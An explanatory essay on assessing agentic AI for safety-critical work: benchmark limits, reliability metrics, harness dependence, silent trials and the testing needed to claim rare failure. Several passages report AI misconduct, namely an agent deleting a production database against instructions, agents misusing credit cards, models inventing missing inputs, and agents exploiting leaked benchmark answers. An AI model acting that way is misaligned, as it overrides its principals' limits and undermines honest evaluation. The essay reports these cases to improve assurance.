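# Evaluating agentic AI for safety-critical use: benchmarks, field trials and the transfer of evidence

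## What is an agentic system in a safety-critical setting, and what would count as assurance?

An agentic AI system, or agent, is an AI model together with the software and tools it uses to plan and take a sequence of actions. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which on its own takes in text and returns text. In an agent, the model's output can start a database query, change a file or move a laboratory instrument, and the software returns the result to the model as new input.

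Most agents run on the same cycle. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) divides it into observing, reasoning, acting and updating. The agent takes in information about its surroundings, such as a sensor reading, a document or the result of its last action. The model then chooses a next step, often by drafting a plan and comparing alternatives. The agent issues a command or calls a tool, stores the result in memory, and repeats the cycle until it meets a stopping condition. A mistake in one cycle becomes input to the next, so errors can build up over a long task, and some actions can't be undone.

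In an office, such a mistake usually leads to lost money or embarrassment. In a safety-critical setting, such as a clinic, chemical plant or power station, a failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Anyone who wants to use an agent there needs assurance, which is justified confidence that a stated claim about the system holds in a stated context. An impressive demonstration also produces confidence, but that confidence is usually not tied to a stated claim or context.

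### The thing under test

The model is only one part of an agentic system. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of work available by the end of August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) write the unit of evaluation as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and limits. E is the environment in which the agent acts, and U is the user or institution that gives it a goal and the authority to pursue it. A result for one combination does not automatically apply to another. Their clearest evidence comes from coding agents, where redesigning the commands and feedback can change what an agent gets done while the model stays the same.

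*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts hardware and human operators as parts of an AI system. Zhu and Cai deliberately exclude from S people who bear the consequences without having delegated anything or operated the agent, such as the mechanic who opens the pipe in a chemical plant.

Much of a system's safety-relevant behaviour can depend on the harness. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), an open-source platform for chemical engineering, the engineering modules contain no calls to an LLM. Agents propose steps and deterministic commands do the calculations, although the agents wrote some of the calculation scripts in the platform's own case study. Short instruction files tell the agent which inputs a task needs, which tools to call and which decisions are left to people. When a required fact is missing, the software stops and returns a question,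 which the agent answers or passes on. If the harness instead let the same model guess the missing fact, it would be a different system with its own failure rate.

### An invented example: planning an isolation

Before a mechanic opens a pump, somebody has to isolate it, meaning cut it off from everything that could hurt the mechanic. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), the United States workplace-safety rule on the subject, covers electrical, mechanical, hydraulic, pneumatic, chemical, thermal and any other energy. An isolating device has to block that energy physically, as a hand-operated circuit breaker or a line valve does. A push button does not qualify because it is part of the control circuit.

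Planners do much of this work on drawings. *Human Factors Issues in Control of Work Systems* (Henderson, Hunter and Embrey, 2017), which draws on about ten years of consultancy for UK major-hazard sites, describes how planners choose the standard of isolation, prepare the permit and the isolation certificate, and mark up the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how pipes, valves and instruments connect. For larger jobs, the operating team then closes and secures the valves before handing over to maintenance. The UK regulator, HSE, gives guidance on all of these steps in *The safe isolation of plant and equipment* (2006).

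A hypothetical agent reads a work order and the plant's drawings, then lists the valves to close and the breakers to open before maintenance. It fails if its plan does not isolate every source of hazardous energy. Plant A keeps its drawings current. Plant B is older, and its drawings are unreliable because they omit decades of small modifications. At plant B, the agent can follow the drawings correctly and still produce a plan that is wrong for the actual pipes.

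The idea is plausible, since *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) describes ChatP&ID, a system that lets LLMs work with such drawings. But *From Detection to Action* (2026), a study of LLM agents that respond to plant faults, argues that the abilities LLMs have shown in process plants are not yet enough for deployable fault handling where safety is at stake. Two of its reasons apply equally to isolation. The first is that plant knowledge is scattered across many kinds of document, and text search often misses the relationships between items. The second is that proposed actions rarely come with an auditable trace and explicit checks against the plant's limits.

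A wrong plan is also harder to catch than a wrongly closed valve. Many sites require an independent check in the field, but Henderson and colleagues point out that the checker mainly compares the valves with the certificate, and may not know whether the certificate lists the right ones. They suggest a second check of the plan for larger isolations. This is based on consultants' experience rather than counted data, but the mechanism is plausible.

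### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. Harm is the injury or damage, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. In October 2024, contract workers at the PEMEX Deer Park refinery in Texas opened the wrong flange, a bolted joint in a pipe. About 27,000 pounds of hydrogen sulfide escaped, killing two workers and injuring 13, according to Safety+Health's *Fatal gas release at chemical facility prompts push for safe planning protocols*. The hazard was a joint with toxic gas behind it and a crew about to unbolt it, and the harm was the deaths and injuries. The official investigation, CSB's *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026), lists equipment identification and work permitting among the safety issues.

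Al-Refai and colleagues note that engineers commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. This is different from freedom from failure. Suppose one in 1,000 of the invented agent's plans leaves something open, and the crew's test of the isolation catches nine in ten of those. Then one job in 10,000 goes ahead with live energy behind the joint. OSHA requires procedures to include such a test. But this calculation holds only if the test can find what the plan missed. At plant B, a forgotten pipe may not appear on any drawing, so the agent and the tester can both overlook it, and the catch rate falls well below nine in ten.

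So a failure rate means little without its operating context: the tasks, equipment, people, procedures and conditions covered by the safety claim. Standards such as ISO 21448 use a related term, the operational design domain. Under these standards, a system should detect when it has left that domain and fall back to safe behaviour.

Within a context, the operational profile is how often each kind of case occurs in actual use. Some isolations are easy. OSHA waives the written procedure for a machine that meets eight conditions, among them a single energy source that is easy to identify, no stored energy, and one lock that is enough to lock the machine out. Harder ones involve several lines and several kinds of energy. Suppose the invented agent gets 1 easy plan in 10,000 wrong and 1 hard plan in 100. If 90% of jobs are easy, its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1.1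 in 1,000. During a big maintenance shutdown, half the jobs might be hard, and the rate would rise to about 5 in 1,000 with no change to the agent.

### Levels of authority

An agent's level of authority is how far it may act alone. Zhu and Cai describe a range from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct changes in the world. For the isolation agent, it helps to split that range into four levels.

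- Advising: a human planner writes the plan and consults the agent's list.
- Acting after approval: the agent's list becomes the isolation certificate once an engineer has signed it.
- Acting with sampled review: certificates go straight to the field crew, and an engineer checks, say, one in twenty.
- Acting unreviewed within limits: for some narrow class of job, perhaps single pumps on cold-water lines, the agent issues certificates and nobody reviews them.

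Even at the last level, the agent never operates a valve. Under the OSHA rule, only the authorised employees who carry out the maintenance may apply the locks.

The level of authority depends on the chosen harness and procedures, so even a very capable model can have little authority. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a design for process plants in which the LLM never holds execution authority. A validator checks every proposal, and if it rejects one, a conventionally engineered fallback takes over. Each step up in authority removes a chance for a person to stop a bad plan, so assurance has to rely more on evidence about the agent itself.

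### Kinds of evidence, roughly in order

Zhu and Cai sort evidence about agents by its source, such as a peer-reviewed benchmark, a controlled physical experiment or a company preview. For each source, they give the strongest defensible use and what it typically misses. The table below adapts their scheme to the order a plant might gather evidence, and adds silent trials and operating records. Silent and supervised trials are both field trials, meaning planned tests in the real setting with real users or equipment.

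| Kind of evidence | For the invented agent | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One correct plan for one pump | Proof of concept: the system can do the task at least under favourable conditions | How often it fails |
| Benchmark | 200 old work orders with agreed answers | Performance on those tasks, with that model, harness and scoring method | Cases outside the set, live conditions, change over time |
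| Simulation | A software copy of the plant, with deliberate drawing errors | Behaviour in rare or dangerous situations, repeated at will | Whether the copy matches the plant where it matters |
| Silent trial | A plan for every real job over three months, with nobody acting on it | Performance on real inputs as they arrive | Effects on people, and the consequences of the agent's own actions |
| Supervised trial | Real use, with an engineer approving every plan | How agent, people and procedures work together, and the ordinary failures | Rare failures, and performance without the supervisor |
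| Operating record | Logs of every job, including rejected and corrected plans | Operational reliability: how consistently the system performs acceptably in actual use | Other sites, later versions, failures that nobody noticed |

Medicine has the most experience with silent trials, and one case shows their value. *The silent trial* reports on a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney condition, in infants. The model ran on new patients in real time while clinicians could not see its output. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random affected patient above a random unaffected one, fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. This harmed no patients because nobody had acted on the model's output. The team traced the drop to shifts in the patients' ages and in which kidney was obstructed, and to a change of image format. After corrections, the AUC rose to between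 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

That system was a prediction model, though, and a silent trial leaves more of an agent untested. Nobody carries out the agent's plans, so the trial doesn't test how it acts or how it responds to problems such as the seized valve its plan would have used. Comparing its plans with a human's can also miss errors. If the human planner at plant B worked from the same faulty drawing, the two plans will agree even though both are wrong. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, finds that silent evaluation is a useful bridge to live use but still has no standard method.

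Two separate fields have arrived at similar sequences for evaluation. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a cardiology review, goes from past data to other hospitals and later periods, then to a silent trial, early clinical use, a randomised trial, and surveillance after deployment. For physical agents, Zhu and Cai start with recorded or simulated conditions, then move to real hardware with inert materials. They follow this with supervised runs that have stop conditions fixed in advance, then introduce deliberate faults, and only then give the agent more freedom. Both sequences are proposals rather than findings, and both aim to learn as much as possible before anyone is exposed to risk.

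The evidence is ordered by exposure, and later evidence does not replace earlier evidence. For example, ten years of operating records at plant A might contain no mislabelled valves, but a simulation can present the agent with a hundred in an afternoon.

### From "it worked here" to a claim

Zhu and Cai insist that demonstrating a capability does not establish how often a system succeeds. For example, an agent that gets three plans in ten wrong will still pass a single demonstration seven times in ten, and five in a row about one time in six.

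To justify using a system in a particular setting, engineers can write a safety case, which lays out their evidence and explains step by step why it shows that the risks there are acceptable. For the invented agent, it might include the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the plans from version 3, counted before any engineer reviews them, leave a source of hazardous energy open. The claim would apply to planned pump maintenance at plant A, using drawings that staff have verified within the past year.

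The opening words specify the context. The failure rate is an average over that context's operational profile, so the test cases have to follow the same mix or the analyst has to reweight them. The 95% is a confidence level: if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, a test record this good would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not cover errors in the set-up, such as test cases that were easier than real ones or grading mistakes. The phrase about review means that mistakes an engineer caught still count as the agent's failures.

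Published work on agents mostly falls short of this. Zhu and Cai distinguish between better choices of action, a wider range of possible actions, and better assurance. The work they examined often documents the first two more directly than assurance. Their review is selective, so this is a judgement about the literature rather than a measurement of it.

The claim also applies only to plant A. Using it to support the agent at plant B would be evidence transfer, the use of results from one operating context or system version to support a claim about another. The transfer could fail even if the model and harness were identical, because the claim depends on verified drawings and plant B has none. According to the fault-control tutorial, the data schema carries over from plant to plant, but engineers have to collect the drawings, interlock lists and operating limits again for each new plant, and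 people still have to review whatever software extracts from the safety-critical documents.

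## Why does a high benchmark score not show that an agent is reliable in operation?

Most agent benchmarks score an agent by the share of tasks it solves when it tries each one once. Suppose the invented isolation agent writes plans for 200 old work orders and 190 match the agreed answers, a score of 95%. The plant's operators would still lack most of the information they need. The score does not show whether the agent would solve the same 190 tomorrow, or what it would do with a work order that has a typo or a missing valve number. It also does not show how dangerous the ten wrong plans were, whether the agreed answers were right, or whether the same model would score as well in a different harness.

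Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure several of these things separately.

### Twelve metrics instead of one

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which asks questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The agent passes if its final answer matches a stored one. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and passes if the booking database ends up in the right state. The team used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

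Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions. It then faced five rewordings of each task, runs in which tools failed at random, and runs in which they returned the same information in a different format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate language model checked the record of its actions for broken rules. The team used these results to calculate twelve metrics in four dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

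| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | How close repeated runs of a task come to always succeeding or always failing |
| | Actions, by type | Similarity between runs in the mix of actions |
| | Actions, by order | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Steadiness between runs in cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
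| | Environment | The same ratio, with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same ratio, with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Probability that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
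| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it did break one |

The overall reliability score does not include safety. It is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and predictability is measured only by the Brier score.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks will arrive, or what conditions the guarantee covers. That is a fair argument about a general assistant with access to the whole web, but the isolation agent has a much narrower job. The plant's staff can define a failure as a plan that leaves a source of energy open, count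 the kinds of job that come in, and write down the conditions. They can therefore aim for an actual failure rate. None of the twelve metrics is a failure rate, though they can help to find where the failures come from.

### Two agents that both score 90%

A 90% score on a single benchmark run does not show whether an agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, or solves every task nine times in ten and fails at random.

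Two agents with the same average score of 90% can differ in how consistently they succeed. Suppose the first always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has an independent 90% chance of success on every run of every task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds in all five runs on 90% of tasks, but the second is expected to do so on only 59% (0.9⁵). Researchers call this measure pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in every one of k runs. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the share that an agent solves in at least one of k runs, on which the second agent would be expected to score more than 99.99% over five runs.

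Outcome consistency captures the same difference. For T tasks, where p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task t, the formula is:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. In the long run, the first agent, whose result on each task never changes, scores 1. The second, which solves each task 90% of the time, scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. With only five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.71 on average, since it would solve some tasks all five times by luck.

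The team's first version of this formula was wrong. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, that version gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored no better than one that succeeded about half the time. Four outside readers spotted the mistake, and the current figures use the corrected version.

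On those figures, the highest outcome consistency of any agent is 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. This means that between 14% and 20% of the agent's tasks had different outcomes across five runs. Its accuracy was 79.0%. Consistency can also vary widely between benchmarks for the same model. On Princeton University's *Agent*, the results page for GPT-5.5, overall consistency is 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

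This variation appeared even though the team had set the models' temperature to zero wherever it could. Temperature controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word, and at zero the model picks the most likely one. The remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load, except in reasoning models, which don't let users change the temperature. An agent tuned for the best accuracy might need a higher temperature, so consistency in operation could be lower than the team measured.

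The agents also repeated their choice of actions more consistently than the order. For the dashboard's top-ranked agent, the similarity was 0.87 for types of action and 0.78 for sequence. Variation in order would be awkward for an auditor in any setting, and in isolation work it could have physical consequences wherever a line has to be shut before somebody drains it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

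Whether the first agent is safer depends on whether the plant can work out which jobs it fails. If it can, and they are perhaps the jobs with steam heating, it can send those to a human planner and use the agent for the rest. If nobody has found the pattern, running the agent again won't help, because it will make the same mistake and the repeated answer will look like confirmation. Rerunning the second agent does reveal its mistakes. If its runs are independent, at least two runs out of three would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single run.

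An agent can also score high on consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks. The weakest agent on the dashboard solves 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, well above the 0.71 of an agent that solves 71.1%. The same problem affects the overall reliability score, which is 0.76 for one agent with 27.6% accuracy and 0.73 for another with 52.8%. The reliability score should therefore be read together with accuracy.

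Commercial testing has produced results similar to the academic ones. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports on 18 models that attempted routine office workflows five times each. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 52% of the tasks in all five runs. Toloka used its own tasks, and it benefits from finding problems because it sells AI testing and data. Five runs are also far too few to reveal a rare failure. An agent that fails a task once in 100 attempts will pass all five runs about 95% of the time.

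### Clean inputs

Benchmark tasks tend to be complete and well written. To test how much that matters, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but all the facts intact. On the dashboard, the ratio of accuracy on the reworded instructions to accuracy on the originals ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. The worst-affected agent therefore lost about a quarter of its usual successes when the instructions were reworded.

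The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. The team attributes this to the number of valid actions available. An airline agent has few, so it often makes the same tool calls despite a slight misreading, whereas on the open web a slight misreading can start an entirely different search. The isolation agent falls somewhere between the two, because a plant has a fixed list of valves but a misread equipment number produces an otherwise valid plan for the wrong pump.

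Tool failures and format changes did far less damage, and most agents scored close to 1 on both. This is encouraging, but the test of tool failures was gentle. The team set the probability of a fault at 0.2 per call. In the paper's pseudocode, however, the software that injects the fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would face a lasting failure on about 2% of calls.

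Nine in ten of the injected faults also gave the agent an explicit sign of failure, such as a timeout or a server error. At plant B, the main danger is a drawing that opens normally but omits a pipe. An agent can score 1.00 for fault robustness without being tested on any fault like this. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use, and they did not include deliberate attacks.

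Other studies have looked at incomplete rather than untidy inputs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a narrative synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, describes a 2024 test in which users left out information that a tool needed. The models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking. The harness in ChemE-as-Code stops and returns a question when information is missing, but a benchmark with complete instructions would not show the benefit of doing so.

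The synthesis also describes web agents that solved 40–50% of short tasks but under 10% when the same tasks came inside a long history of earlier interactions, even though the model's input still contained the relevant facts. That study dates from 2025 and newer models may well cope better, but a test of short, separate tasks can't be used to check whether they do.

An agent may also do well on each part of a task but fail at the whole. In TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent has to meet many requirements in one itinerary, GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time, though it met single requirements far more often. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, or about 65% when external software checked their work. An isolation plan also has to be right in every part. If an agent gets each of twelve isolation points right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it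 gets the whole plan right only 89% of the time.

### Confidence that doesn't pick out the failures

A plant could tolerate a fairly unreliable agent if the agent flagged its own bad plans. An engineer would review the flagged plans and let the rest run. This works only if the agent states lower confidence in wrong plans than in correct ones.

Even when an agent is well calibrated, its confidence may not help the engineer decide which plans to check. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether a plan is right or wrong. Discrimination, the second predictability metric in the table, measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is an AUC, like the one in the kidney trial, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

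Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models had got worse. On the dashboard, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75 across the 15 agents. The most accurate agent, with 80.0% accuracy, has the lowest discrimination, so its confidence gives almost no indication of when it is wrong.

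The Brier score is supposed to cover both calibration and discrimination, but it can rise with accuracy even when neither improves. The agent that always reports 80% and succeeds 80% of the time would score 0.84, while one that always reports 50% and succeeds half the time would score 0.75, although neither has any discrimination. The predictability part of the paper's reliability total is therefore less independent of accuracy than intended, and anyone planning to route work by confidence should look at discrimination directly.

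Self-rating is also only one way to get a confidence figure. The team chose it because ordinary users of commercial models can't see the internal probabilities, and using a second model as a judge adds cost and delay. The operator of a chemical plant might decide that the extra cost and delay were worth it.

### Failures that all count the same

Most benchmarks mark a task right or wrong. Two wrong isolation plans would each lose one point, even if one left a cold-water drain open and the other left hydrogen sulfide behind the joint.

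A benchmark that marks only the result can also pass an agent that acted dangerously. τ-bench checks the final state of the database, so an agent that skips the identity check and then changes the right customer's booking will pass. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used language models to search agents' logs for such behaviour and found that some agents had misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks.

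Rabanser and colleagues define the safety score as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. The most severe violation in a task counts as 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Averaging can give the same score to agents that pose very different risks. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. The researchers therefore keep safety out of the overall score, where good consistency could hide violations further, and recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard limit.

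A plant would need a different severity scale, because this one counts the worst category, which includes destroyed data and compromised systems, only four times as much as the mildest. No plant would treat four minor paperwork errors as equal to one death. The judge is a language model, GPT-4o, and the paper lists the judge's reliability among its limitations.

With those cautions, the results show progress. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common were wrong charges and refunds.

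The paper opens with cases where agents that had seemed capable failed in use. In one, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The authors think their metrics could have exposed the weakness beforehand, for example by testing whether the agent still obeyed the ban when the request was reworded. This is a reasonable guess in hindsight, since they did not run the agents involved.

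### Wrong answer keys and leaked ones

It is often a mistake to trust the benchmark itself. When Cuadron and colleagues checked τ-bench in 2025, reducing it to 26 tasks, they found wrong answers in the key and instructions with more than one reasonable reading. Princeton University's *Provider*, a results page for Google's models, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the verified ones. If the model performed the same way in both sets of runs, it scored only about 32% on the faulty tasks.

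Its predictability rose from 0.56 to 0.78 at the same time. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Robustness fell from 0.96 to 0.93, so cleaning up a benchmark doesn't raise every score.

Leaked answers can inflate benchmark scores. A Princeton University team lists three leaks in its own test setup that could lead agents to the answers to the GAIA benchmark. A file containing the correct answer was stored in a folder that the agent could open. File paths contained the benchmark's name, which revealed that the agent was being tested. Copies of the answers were also online, and many agents went straight to them. The team blocked all three leaks.

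The same audit also found faults that had made agents look worse than they were. Every task with an Excel spreadsheet had failed because a piece of software was missing. Agents also had a way to open files in restricted folders but no way to write them.

Even these careful researchers, who study the weaknesses of agent benchmarks, found answers in an open folder. A plant building its first test set should expect similar trouble. Suppose that the planners who wrote the agreed answers for those 200 old work orders missed a valve in two of them. A perfect agent would then score 99%, and an agent that repeated the planners' mistakes would score 100%. No amount of testing against an answer key with that many errors can support a claim of fewer than 1 wrong plan in 1,000. More broadly, Albayaydh and colleagues point out that some apparent progress in agents may come from correcting earlier measurement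 errors.

### The same model in another harness

A benchmark score reflects the harness used to run the model as well as the model itself. Claude Opus 4.5 has three scores on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from the original code. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 33.33% with a general-purpose harness and 42.22% with one built for the benchmark. A later Princeton results page, *Claude Opus 4.5*, lists 77.78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. The Claude Code run also cost the least, at about $87 compared with $127 and $169 for the other two.

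The team then corrected some grading errors by hand, which widened the gap further. According to Princeton University's *HAL*, the team now considers the benchmark solved. The scores from before the switch might have suggested that the model was years away from doing this work.

A better harness can also change how models compare. On 17 tasks from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% without an agentic harness. With the harness, they scored 87.9% and 88.3%, which cut GPT-5.5's lead from 8.5 points to 0.4. A buyer choosing between the two would therefore learn very little from their scores without the harness.

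The choice of harness also limits what the reliability results show. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark, and for GAIA it was the same general-purpose harness with which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.33% on CORE-Bench. Some of the inconsistency they measured may come from the harness, and they say that other harnesses could give quite different reliability profiles. The plant therefore has to test the isolation agent in the harness it will use in operation, and again if the supplier changes how the software reads drawings.

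### How long a task, and how often?

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes 50% of the time. In METR's original 2025 study, as summarised by Albayaydh and colleagues, the best models succeeded almost always on tasks that took people under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took over four hours. The 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, so those task lengths are long out of date.

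A 50% success rate is a sensible threshold for tracking progress, because a test can locate the curve of success against task length most precisely there. It is far too low for a safety claim, and the time horizon, meaning the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, shrinks quickly as the required rate rises.

An agent's success rate can fall quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, meaning that it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, and its odds of success fall to a third each time the task length doubles. It would then succeed on about 99% of four-minute tasks and 10% of four-hour tasks, which is close to the pattern in the original study. These figures are illustrative and are not METR's.

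| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 3.3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 46 seconds |

This model's horizon falls by more than half when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. At 99.9%, the level that the isolation claim requires, the model can handle only tasks that take a human less than a minute. The last two rows deserve little weight even as an illustration, because they depend on the assumed curve holding at very high success rates, where a handful of badly written tasks can determine the result. A plant that needs 99.9% reliability has to test for it on its own tasks.

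### Would a capable enough agent make all this unnecessary?

One could object that reliability problems will disappear as accuracy improves, so developers should keep raising accuracy. An agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent and can accurately report 100% confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds at perfect accuracy, and compare it to fairness, where a classifier that is never wrong is never unfair to any group. But they reply that current agents are nowhere near perfect accuracy, and they expect this to last because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. When agents do make errors, two with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as the two 90% agents do.

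The point about harder benchmarks doesn't help much with a fixed job. Isolating a pump doesn't get harder as models improve, so an agent could in principle get very close to perfect on one plant's ordinary work. Some of the metrics would then lose their use. Outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², where a is accuracy. At 80% accuracy that floor is 0.36, so consistency could still vary widely. At 99% it is 0.96, and measuring consistency separately would add little.

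High accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be, but it does not guarantee robustness or limit the severity of failures. An agent that is right on 99% of clean work orders can do much worse on messy ones, and an error in the remaining 1% can kill somebody.

The best evidence for the objection is the drop in broken rules. On the dashboard, the weakest agent broke a rule in 33% of tasks, while the six most reliable agents did so in 1–6%. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the drop came from general capability or from training aimed at safety, though the authors suspect safety training. Rule-breaking is also only loosely linked to accuracy. One agent with an accuracy of 46.7% broke rules in 3% of tasks, and another with 79.0% did so in 6%.

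Severity has improved less. Among the same six agents, the harm score ranges from 0.45 to 0.88, and among the other nine from 0.39 to 0.73. The better agents break rules much less often, but for some of them the average violation is still about medium severity. Because violations are now few, these averages are based on little data.

The paper's main finding is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability probably did improve less than accuracy. The dashboard shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. But the size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. Most agents were already near the top of the robustness scale and had little room to rise. Outcome consistency can also fall when an agent gets better. If an agent went from solving each task 10% of the time to 60%, its score would drop from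 0.64 to 0.04, although any user would prefer the second version. The paper itself describes its choice of metrics as subjective.

How much this matters depends on the agent's authority. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. If the isolation agent only advises, the planner loses some time when a list is erratic, but if the agent issues certificates that nobody reviews, the erratic list goes straight to the crew.

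There is also some evidence that a stronger model can do worse at a particular job. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with versions of GPT-5.6, two of which beat it on most public agent tests. On 711 private office workflows, every GPT-5.6 configuration scored lower than its GPT-5.5 counterpart. The newer models more often found the right information and then kept going, creating duplicate records or re-entering values. In workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably solved and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures were unnecessary actions or wrong written values. This is one vendor's test on tasks that outsiders can't inspect, but a company that had upgraded because of the public scores would have got an agent that did those workflows worse.

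## How much testing does a claim of rare failure need?

An operator can show that the isolation agent is roughly competent by testing it on a few hundred of the plant's own work orders. Supporting a claim that it almost never fails takes thousands or tens of thousands, and some systems would need more tests than anyone could finish.

### A clean test

Suppose the agent gets any given plan wrong with probability p, and each plan is an independent trial. The chance that it gets n plans in a row right is (1 − p)^n. When p is high, a long clean run is unlikely, so a clean run counts as evidence against high values of p. The convention at 95% confidence is to reject every p that would give a clean run 5% of the time or less. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so:

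p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen trials this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Plans tested | Highest failure rate not ruled out, no wrong plans | The same, one wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

A record of 250 clean plans can't rule out an agent that gets one plan in 84 wrong. Utah chose the same number of cases as a gate in a trial of AI prescription renewals. The claim proposed earlier for plant A, fewer than 1 wrong plan in 1,000, needs about 3,000 clean plans, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. If the invented plant plans 2,000 isolations a year, testing would take 18 months for the weaker claim and 15 years for the stronger one.

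The last column follows from the same reasoning. With one wrong plan in the test, the operator looks for the p at which a result this good, meaning no failures or one, would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

If one of n tested plans fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.74/n, more than 50% higher than with no failures. An operator who wants to allow for one failure and still claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 has to test about 4,740 plans. The operator has to set that allowance before testing starts. A tester who sees a failure and continues until the bound looks acceptable gets several chances to pass, which lowers the real confidence below 95%.

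Allowing for a failure is often sensible, because a test that permits none can also reject good agents. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 plans, a tenth of the claimed rate, would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in a 3,000-plan test.

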